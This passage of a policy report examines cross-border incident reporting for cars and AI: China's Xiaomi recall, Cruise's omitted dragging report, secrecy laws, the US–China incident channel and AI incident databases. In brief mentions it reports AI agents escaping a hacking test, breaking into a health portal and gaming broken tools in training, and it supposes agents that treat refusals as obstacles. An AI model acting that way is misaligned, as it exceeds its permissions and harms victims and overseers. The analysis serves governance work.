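In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approves vehicle models for sale and registers software updates, while the State Administration for Market Regulation runs recalls. Since 2020, carmakers that fix a safety defect by remote update have had to file the fix as a recall, so that they can't remove evidence of the defect without disclosing it. In a joint notice in February 2025, the two agencies tightened control of updates and told carmakers to report safety incidents and accidents involving driver assistance.

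On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to data Xiaomi released, the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on. The system warned of an obstacle, the driver took over, and within a few seconds the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h. A rule that counted only crashes with the system still on would have excluded this one, although the crash falls within both the American and the UN time limits.

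In April the ministry called in about 60 carmakers and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly and stop exaggerating what it can do. In September, almost six months after the crash, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars. According to the recall notice, the motorway assistance might fail to recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. Xiaomi fixed the problem by remote update. That month the ministry published a draft compulsory safety standard for driver assistance.

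Other carmakers could learn from the recall that such a weakness existed, but its wording was too general for an engineer abroad to know which kind of barrier or road layout to test. China doesn't appear to publish crash-by-crash data like NHTSA's or the distance cars travel with driver assistance on, so outsiders can't tell whether the SU7 was unusually dangerous or its crash got unusual attention.

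According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative at the January 2026 UN meeting asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of Regulation 171 had made driving safe enough, since China was watching them while writing its own standard. Distance and crash figures from Europe would help answer that question.

### What Cruise left out

The reliability of a failure rate depends on the reports used to calculate it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

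Cruise met federal and state officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says the video it saw ended at the first stop and nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The department heard about the dragging from another government agency and asked for the complete recording. It received the recording on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the standing order had left out the dragging.

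A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the staff at those meetings knew what had happened. They had meant to show the dragging on video rather than describe it, but a poor internet connection interfered with the playback.

Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It also paid $112,500 to the state commission that regulates taxi services. The total, about $2.1 million, was small for a company that had cost General Motors billions, and losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more.

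The human driver largely caused the first collision. Only the dragging came from a fault in Cruise's software, which misjudged the collision and started a manoeuvre meant for minor crashes. Cruise left out the dragging, the one part of the event that other robotaxi developers could learn from. The omission didn't change the crash count, so no statistical check would have caught it. Officials found it because two agencies compared what they knew, which is an argument for sending reports of serious incidents to more than one body. The omission also makes Tesla's redactions more worrying, because victims, witnesses and local police can't spot what is missing from a narrative they aren't allowed to read.

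Reports that a problem has been solved need checking too. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses, and said it had fully deployed the fix by 17 November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, and the standing order covers only crashes, so the problem would not have appeared in the order's data.

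### How a defect in one country leads to action in another

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot controls did too little to prevent misuse. Just over three weeks later, China's market regulator announced a recall of about 1.6 million Teslas for much the same reason. The timing suggests that the first recall led to the second, but neither Tesla nor the regulator explained the link.

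The path is much better documented in the Volkswagen emissions case, which involved pollution, not crashes. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had American engineers test diesel cars on the road, and two Volkswagens far exceeded the legal limits. The group published the results in 2014, and California's air regulator started asking questions. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults, then admitted in September 2015 that its software recognised official tests and cut emissions only during them. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced this on 18 September. On 15 October Germany's vehicle authority ordered a recall of about 2.4 million cars, and China's quality regulator announced a small recall of imported diesels that month.

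European scientists had known for years that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in tests, but Europe learned the cause from a public announcement in the United States. A confidential message between the American and German regulators might have led to the same recall in Germany, but China would have learned of the cause only if someone had included it in the exchange.

As with medical devices, the law can also require companies to tell regulators in one country about recalls in another. Ford began replacing Firestone tyres on its vehicles in Saudi Arabia in 1999, a year before the American recall, and no law required it to tell NHTSA. Congress changed the law in 2000, and a manufacturer now has five working days to tell NHTSA about a safety recall abroad if it sells the same or a substantially similar vehicle in the United States. China's recall regulation also requires carmakers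 to file information about their recalls in other countries.

### Exposure data from AI developers

AI has no single equivalent of distance, because a chatbot conversation and a week of unsupervised programming carry different risks. A developer could supply several measures:

| Measure | Suited to | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | Short, similar jobs | One task may take three seconds and another three days |
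| Agent hours | Long jobs | A faster model does more in each hour |
| Actions on outside systems | Break-ins, deleted files, unwanted purchases | The developer may not see tools that a customer runs |
| Users by country | Harms to chatbot users | Other companies' products built on the model hide who uses it |

Developers already calculate such figures when they want to. OpenAI's estimate of mental health risk among ChatGPT users, for example, depends on a count of users. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests works out to about four intrusions per 100,000 runs. That is a real incident rate, but it applies to agents told to hack and can't predict what agents will do in ordinary office work. OpenAI has given only a rough total for its runs, not broken down by type of task, so outsiders can't calculate a similar rate.

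For the rates to mean much, developers would have to break the figures down by model version and by what the agent was allowed to do. Otherwise a company could halve its apparent rate by adding millions of harmless tasks, such as summarising emails, as a robotaxi company could by driving round an empty suburb at night. Breaking the figures down by country would show whether forty reports from Germany and eight from Portugal reflect a difference in safety or just more users in Germany.

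Companies have reasons to refuse. Usage figures by country and product would show competitors and investors where a developer is gaining or losing customers. A published failure rate could be cited in a lawsuit, and the first company to publish one would look bad beside rivals that had published nothing. Counting usage also costs money, although developers that bill by usage already do much of it.

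The commercial objection is stronger against publishing detailed figures than against giving them to a regulator in confidence, as car manufacturers do in Europe, and letting the regulator publish rates or broad ranges. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes online platforms publish their average monthly users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as a possible threshold for deciding which AI companies a law covers, and developers would have to count their users anyway under such a law.

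Usage data would still be missing for open-weight models. Their developers can count downloads, but one downloaded copy may run once on a laptop or serve a million people, and nobody has to report how much it is used.

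## Passing a report or warning to another government

An authority that receives an incident report may have information that a regulator in another country needs. Its secrecy rules determine whether it may send the report abroad. Some of these rules forbid sharing. More often, the law doesn't mention foreign governments, so an official who wants to share a report has no procedure to follow and no legal protection if the company objects.

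### California's list of recipients

SB 53 allows the state's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services to pass a critical safety incident report to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". Foreign governments are not on the list. The act doesn't expressly forbid sending them a report, but a court could well treat the list as complete. Even when sending a report to a listed recipient, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity.

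The reports are also exempt from California's Public Records Act. The NTSB released the flight data from China Eastern flight 5735 in response to a records request, but the exemption means a foreign regulator can't count on getting one of these reports that way. The exemption allows the office to refuse a request, but doesn't by itself make it unlawful to share a report.

California's safest official way to get a report to another government is to send it through the federal government. SB 53 sets no conditions on what the federal government does with a report, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and an agency could classify a report it thought sensitive. California might never learn whether the federal government passed the report on.

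Anyone abroad should be able to read the office's anonymised annual summaries, but the summaries will be of limited use to engineers. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Only a few companies train frontier models, so readers could identify the developer even from an account without names, which gives the office a reason to remove more detail. A regulator in Brazil might learn that California reviewed one case of loss of control, but not how the developer lost control.

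### The EU's confidentiality article

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets and source code. Article 55 applies the same protection to what developers of general-purpose models report.

Unlike SB 53, the Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU. Article 78(5) allows this where necessary, if they have "bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangements guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality" with those regulators and the exchange complies with the relevant international and trade agreements. No such arrangement for AI incident reports appears to be public. Until one exists, the AI Office has no clear basis under Article 78(5) for sending a developer's confidential report to the US, Chinese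 or Australian government.

The AI Office could still send a warning that contains nothing confidential. Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties concerning "the dissemination of warnings", including in cross-border cooperation. The wording doesn't limit this to cooperation between member states, though the drafters may have had mainly that in mind. If agents built on a certain model were deleting hospital records, the AI Office could plausibly warn other governments about this without disclosing how the developer had trained the model.

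Since 2006, the European Commission has given Chinese authorities information from the EU's rapid alert system about dangerous consumer goods made in China, such as toys and electrical appliances, so that they can trace the manufacturers. Both sides accept this simple purpose. A similar arrangement for AI would be harder to agree on because a fault in a frontier model is more commercially and militarily sensitive than a fault in a toy or an appliance.

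### China's limits on sending information abroad

Chinese law places its tightest limits on companies and researchers:

- The 2021 rules on security vulnerabilities in network products forbid people who find or collect such flaws from giving unpublished information about them to anyone overseas except the product's provider. Providers must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days.
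- Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000).
- The state secrets law, which China revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. A state body needs to go through an official procedure before it gives a secret to foreigners. The law also tells agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if they leaked.

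It is not fully settled how these rules apply to AI, including whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in a network product. The EU's AI Office might count as a law enforcement body because it can investigate companies for breaking the AI Act, but a foreign research institute probably would not.

Suppose a developer in Shanghai found that its agent had broken into an Australian health portal, as OpenAI's agent did. On a cautious reading of the 2021 rules, the developer could describe the flaw to the agency that provides the portal but not to Australia's cyber agency. It would also want approval before sending its logs to the Australian police. OpenAI needed no such approval before it emailed Australia.

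None of these rules prevents the Chinese government from warning another government. The bodies that grant approval are part of the state, so senior leaders could decide to allow a warning. But if the government decides not to give one, a Chinese company or researcher has few lawful ways to warn foreign authorities.

| | Forbidden | Allowed on conditions | Not provided for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Annual summaries that compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Passing a report to the federal government or a state agency | Sending a report to a foreign government |
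| European Union | Disclosing confidential information without a legal basis | Exchange with a foreign regulator under a confidentiality arrangement | A duty to warn a country outside the EU |
| China | Giving unpublished flaws to anyone abroad except the provider; giving stored data to foreign law enforcement without approval | State bodies sharing secrets through the official procedure | A duty to warn a foreign government of an AI failure |

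### The case for withholding details

A full account of a failure can also show readers how to repeat it. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's hacking test exploited software flaws that the maker didn't know about. Anyone who read an exact description of those flaws before the maker fixed them could have used them to attack its other customers.

An incident report can also reveal to a rival what a model can do. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, favours talks between the US and China but argues that the governments shouldn't explain how they try to get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology.

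Distrust can make even an honest warning hard to use. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. A notice about a foreign competitor's product could be a fair safety warning or a commercial attack, and the public can't easily tell which.

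A government can often share an incident's cause and remedy without revealing the exact method used. For example, an attacker gains nothing from OpenAI's advice to look for test tasks that have no solution, or from the finding that training had rewarded agents for getting around broken tools. The government can share the method once the flaw is fixed, or keep it secret.

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further by proposing that both countries commit to publishing their latest research on alignment and control, meaning methods for getting models to do what people intend and for containing them when they don't. The think tank argues that the United States might benefit from publishing such work even if China did not, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models used in many countries. It also argues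 that better alignment gives no company or country a lasting competitive advantage. That seems too optimistic, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product.

Sharing only the cause works best for failures in testing, monitoring or permissions. It works less well when the cause reveals how to carry out the attack. A warning that a model's filter misses requests phrased in a particular way is close to a set of instructions for getting past it, and attackers already study security patches to work out which flaws were fixed. Such a warning should go only to those who can fix the problem, at least until they have done so.

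### Talks between the United States and China

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two governments then went more than two years without another official conversation about AI.

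At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors would probably begin within four to eight weeks. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that officials were still preparing in early September for the first talks devoted to AI. One of Chen's sources said that the United States had floated asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

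China's position before the talks was less specific. The Center for American Progress describes a post by the state broadcaster CCTV that many people read as setting out Chinese conditions. The post called for distinguishing genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies equally.

On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on AI and trade. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, while China's state news agency mentioned only "issues relating to AI" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Accounts from the next day differ. Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to one report (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). But according to Phoenix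 TV, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed on a hotline or "incident line" (*美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

The two governments confirmed the agreement after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical announcements. Both say the countries agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. The countries also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

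A near miss may have encouraged the United States and China to set up their new channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN story of 18 September about the war with Iran. That spring, an American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The commentary's only basis for linking the incident to the channel is the dates, and neither government has confirmed a link.

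In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to include the direct channel for serious incidents and an exchange of best practice on testing models before release and keeping them under human judgement (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither point covers how the incident channel will work.

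### What is known about the incident channel

As of early December 2026, the two governments have announced the channel, but there is no public evidence that it is operating. Bessent leads on it for the United States. Huxiu's commentary noted in September that no Chinese body had publicly taken responsibility for it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have supplied those details since, or to have reported sending a message, though they could be using the channel in confidence.

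The threshold for an alert also seems unsettled. Huxiu's commentary describes a disagreement over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, with China unwilling to let one side define it. If each country sets its own threshold, the United States might send twenty alerts, receive none, and not know whether China had fewer incidents or a higher threshold.

It is unclear whether an event like the cargo ship case would qualify. An AI system failed, but the urgent message would have been about a military operation, so a military line might be more suitable. The governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

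A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. California may learn of an incident only after 15 days, and may decide not to forward the report to the federal government. China's deadlines are much shorter, but they come from rules about networks in mainland China. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai and damaged only a hospital in Ohio, the developer might not have to report it under those rules.

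### A proposal for a narrow civilian channel

The most developed public proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Between the May summit and the September announcement, Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, set out provisional recommendations for a notification channel with these features:

- It would be bilateral, because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and two parties can agree more easily than many.
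- It would be voluntary and only for communication, with no enforceable commitments.
- It would be narrow, carrying technical facts about shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Hostile acts attributed to a state would go elsewhere.
- Civilian agencies would run it, since military links may be especially vulnerable to political disputes.
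- Officials would use it regularly for routine exchanges, so that it still worked in an emergency.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could lead for the United States, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation supplying technical knowledge. Its Chinese counterpart could be the foreign ministry, supported by the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration itself. Xiao suggests starting smaller, with designated emergency contact points between relevant agencies. Her reason is that the people who understand frontier models mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis.

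China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. Karson and Koh answer that neither side will use the channel as leverage if both expect to benefit from it, and they see signs of a shared concern. China's 2025 national emergency plan, for example, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Karson and Koh concede that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but think fixing that first would take too long.

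Their definition of an incident covers only events that endanger life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. The Medicare breach would almost certainly not have qualified, nor would most of the other failures described so far.

An undated policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, sets a much lower threshold. Governments would tell each other within 48 hours about an AI incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. The cost threshold is less than a third of the one for reporting losses under China's own cybersecurity measures, so each government would be expected to tell a rival about losses that its own companies may not have to report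 at home. A summary would include the nature of the failure and the follow-up measures, which makes it more useful for learning than an emergency alert. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

### The hotlines of 1999 and 2001

Past emergency lines between China and the United States have a poor record. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said the bombing was a mistake caused by outdated maps, but China did not accept this explanation. In April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Karson and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after both events.

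The line that failed linked the two presidents, not their armed forces, so civilian control would not have been enough to get those calls answered. In both cases, the country whose aircraft had been involved wanted to explain itself, and the country receiving the call was angry and had not decided how to respond. An AI accident could produce the same situation, with one government calling to say that its company's model had caused the damage by mistake.

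Limiting the channel to accidents doesn't fully solve this problem, because people may not know in the first hours whether an event is an accident, as in the Hugging Face breach. Under Karson and Koh's proposed rule, a country that believed it was under attack could decide that the event belonged in a different channel.

Their case for regular use is stronger. Calls on the defence telephone link between the United States and China need 48 hours' notice, and China left the link unused during the dispute over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident in 2023. The United States and Russia have risk reduction centres that exchange written messages around the clock, most of them routine. When Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic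 missile launches under a 1988 agreement. A written message doesn't depend on a senior politician being willing to pick up the telephone. Routine exchanges could still stop in a dispute, but officials would notice the silence and would already know whom to contact.

Because participation is voluntary, China can easily join but can also easily stop replying. Two treaties that contain a legal duty offer some evidence of whether one would work better.

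### Treaty duties on nuclear accidents and disease

The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 more than two days after it happened, and only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which both the United States and China belong. If an accident could cause a cross-border release "of radiological safety significance for another State", the country where it happened must notify the affected states "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then supply details such as the cause, if known, and how the situation is likely to develop.

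In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that doesn't occur naturally. No government told the agency of an accident that would explain it. French scientists traced the release to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, and in 2019 a large international group of researchers concluded that the likely source was Mayak, a Russian nuclear plant. Russia denied any accident there. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that the treaty required no notice.

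The duty did not lead to a notification, but other countries learned of the release by measuring it. An AI failure leaves no comparable trace for neighbouring countries to measure, and even its victims may not notice it.

The International Health Regulations require a government to assess an unusual disease event by asking four questions:

1. Is its effect on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
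3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of completing the assessment. The organisation can also ask a government to verify reports from other sources, such as the press, so it doesn't depend entirely on the country concerned.

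On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, to the World Health Organization. Scientists had already shared its genetic sequence, so laboratories elsewhere could quickly check whether their tests and vaccines would still work. Within days, many countries banned travellers from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

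The system had delivered a fast and useful warning, but the country that gave it suffered for doing so. Similarly, if a government promptly reported a failure in its leading AI company's model, other countries might block the model, while a company whose government said nothing could keep its customers.

| Arrangement | Legal duty | Trigger | Time limit | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention | Yes | A release that could matter for another country's radiological safety | "Forthwith" | Other countries' radiation monitors |
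| International Health Regulations | Yes | Yes to two of four questions, or one case of certain diseases | 24 hours after assessment | World Health Organization can seek verification |
| Karson and Koh's proposal | No | Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | None set | None |
| Undated memo | No | Harm to several people, losses above $200,000 or an hour's disruption | 48 hours | Joint working group of developers reviews the reports |
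| Announced US–China channel | None announced | "Serious incidents", undefined | None announced | None announced |

The outside check seems to matter at least as much as the legal duty. For AI, the evidence for such a check could come from victims' server logs, independent researchers or other companies that search their own records, but no organization is responsible for combining it and asking a government for an explanation.

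### Emergency warnings and lessons

A warning and a lesson need different content, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Suppose that agents from an American company are attacking power stations in several countries. The warning might state that the agents are out of their developer's control and that no government sent them, and list the network addresses they use. It would be useful for hours or days, mainly to network defenders and to officials deciding whether to retaliate. It should go out before anyone knows the cause.

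The lesson might come three months later, when investigators report that the agents had learned in training to treat a refusal as an obstacle, and that running them with a different instruction had stopped nearly all the attacks. This would help developers everywhere, including those whose agents had not yet attacked anything. The lesson requires a finished investigation and has to reach people who train or test models, and it can usually wait until the vendor has fixed the flaws.

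A hotline is meant for the first kind of message. Its staff are on duty to reach decision-makers quickly, and Karson and Koh would keep attribution and wider disputes about AI governance out of it. It could still help with learning. An early message could ask the other side to keep logs that a company would otherwise delete, and the same officials could arrange for engineers to talk once the emergency was over. Regular non-emergency exchanges could include summaries of finished investigations, if both governments agreed.

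The dialogue is better suited than the channel to sharing lessons. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly and compare methods for evaluating models, reporting incidents and classifying risks. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices would partly overlap with this. The Geneva talks failed partly because the two sides sent different kinds of experts, so the value of such meetings will depend on whether engineers attend and may speak freely. Xiao wants researchers to be able to take part without risking future travel or academic exchanges.

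Some lessons can spread without an official channel. Engineers in Beijing can read OpenAI's 37-page report on the Hugging Face breach as easily as engineers in London. A developer that publishes the cause and remedy once a flaw is fixed may teach its foreign rivals more than a hotline would, and neither government has to decide what to share with the other.

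## Pooling cases: public databases and exchanges between companies

A published report like OpenAI's covers one serious breach. Faults that cause only a few small failures a year in each country are easier to notice if regulators pool their cases.

### What a pool can detect

Suppose that an AI ordering tool for pharmacies sometimes requests the wrong strength of a drug. Regulators in three jurisdictions each receive an average of two reports a year about this, and each opens an investigation if it gets five within a year. If the reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is λ, the chance of getting exactly k reports is:

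P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

1. With an average of 2, the chances of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 reports are 13.5%, 27.1%, 27.1%, 18.0% and 9.0%. These add up to 94.7%, so a single regulator has about a 5% chance of reaching five.
2. The chance that all three regulators stay below five is 0.947 × 0.947 × 0.947, or 85%. The chance that at least one of them investigates is therefore about 15%.
3. A single pool would get an average of 6 reports. Its chances of getting 0 to 4 add up to 28.5%, so it reaches five about 71% of the time.

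At those rates, regulators working separately would take an average of almost seven years to open an investigation, but less than a year and a half if they pooled their cases.

Part of this gain comes from an easier threshold, since five reports from three jurisdictions is an average of fewer than two from each. Suppose that pharmacists also blame sound tools for their own typing errors, and each sound tool receives an average of one similar report a year in each jurisdiction. (The faulty tool's average of two already includes such errors.) Among 100 sound tools, the separate regulators would investigate about one a year, while the pool would investigate about 18. If the pool raised its threshold to eight reports, it would also investigate about one sound tool a year, but its chance of investigating the faulty one would fall from 71% to 26%, compared with 15% for the separate regulators.

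Duplicate reports inflate the count. If a pharmacy chain files every failure in two of the three jurisdictions, six reports represent only three failures. Analysts who miss the duplicates could open an investigation after three failures, believing there had been six. If they remove the duplicates, the chance of reaching five real failures is 18%. Mismatched definitions hide cases. If one jurisdiction records the wrong orders as human error, the pool contains only four cases on average.

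| Arrangement | Average number counted | Threshold | Chance of investigating the faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator alone | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| At least one of three separate regulators | 2 each | 5 | 15% |
| One pool | 6 | 5 | 71% |
| Pool, but one jurisdiction uses another category | 4 | 5 | 37% |
| Pool, after removing duplicates | 3 | 5 | 18% |
| Pool, with a higher threshold to limit false alarms | 6 | 8 | 26% |

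Reports of AI incidents won't always arrive independently. A bad update can reach every user on the same day and produce dozens of reports in a week, and each regulator would then receive five reports without pooling. Pooling helps most with rare, persistent faults, and it helps only if the reports identify the product and the failure well enough for someone to match them.

### Three public databases

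No official pool of AI incident reports covers the United States, the EU and China. The nearest substitutes are three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the first two, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes what all three record. The database sizes below come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

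| | AI Incident Database | OECD AIM | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Submissions from contributors, mostly news articles | News articles that software groups into events | Public sources that editors search by hand |
| What it includes | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Incidents under the OECD's definition, and hazards | Incidents and controversies, including events that could cause harm |
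| Size | Numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 |
| Classification | Several schemes, none covering every entry | Language models assign the labels | Editors record risk, harm, sector, system and governance |

The AI Incident Database relies on few contributors. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, and according to Mengesha and colleagues 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, about 40 each. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to read one. Editors then accept or reject it under the database's criteria, which expand as new kinds of case appear. CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* also notes that the donations funding such databases are inconsistent.

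AIM is much larger because software compiles it, but not all of its entries are failures. In spring 2026, more than a third were hazards, some of which are only warnings. On 2 December 2026, AIM listed remarks by Elon Musk about human extinction as a hazard, with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm. The previous day, it listed a warning from Denmark's central bank about cyber risks.

AIM can also split one event into several entries. Its software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that it may treat later coverage as a new event. For example, AIM listed Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books as an incident on 2 December, months after a court had approved the settlement. The entry mentions a Croatian novelist's work.

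### How far the databases overlap

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three databases as they stood in early September 2026. They first removed AIM entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. They then grouped records that shared a link, or that had similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to judge which ones described the same incident.

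Combining the three databases and cleaning the data left 9,001 incidents since 2016. AIM alone had listed 9,218 in the spring, so cleaning removed more incidents than the other two databases added. AIM was the only source for 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents (68%), so anyone who relied on the two hand-edited collections would have missed most of the recorded incidents.

Some duplicates probably remain, because the team told the model to keep records apart when unsure rather than risk erasing an incident by merging two different ones. Dates are also unreliable for matching. Where both dates were known, the date in the database was a median of 117 days after the harm began, well outside the 45-day limit.

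Merging databases, even perfectly, can't supply company names that were never recorded. Of 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, 1,706 have no named company that provided or deployed the AI system. A regulator can classify these incidents, for example as deepfake scams, but can't tell whether many of them involved the same company's product.

A single entry may also cover one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. The 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some were composite stories, including one about an OpenAI statement on its users.

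### Coverage of China and other countries

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives counts from the AIAAIC database of 53 incidents in China (5.9%), 59 in the United Kingdom (6.5%) and 424 in the United States (46.9%). China has about twenty times as many people as the United Kingdom and is one of the two leading AI developers, so it is unlikely to have actually had fewer AI incidents.

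An editor's interests can strongly affect what the AI Incident Database covers. About 15 of the 148 incidents it added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Only two of the titles clearly describe events in mainland China, one about a humanoid robot that kicked a boy in Xinjiang and the other about a robotaxi that hit two pedestrians in Hunan. Atherton, an editor of the database, had noticed fake videos around Kosovo's election and then searched back through local news. An earlier roundup by Atherton describes similar searches of Balkan media. Atherton cautions against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A search of Chinese local news might turn up just as many overlooked cases.

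*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports that all three databases rely mainly on English-language sources and probably undercount slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass before it enters a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. Small disadvantages multiply over six filters. As an invented example, suppose an American case has an 80% chance of passing each filter, while a case in a country with fewer reporters and no English-language press has a 50% chance. The database would record about 26% of the American cases and 1.6% of the others. If both countries had the same number of failures, it would contain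 about 17 times as many American cases.

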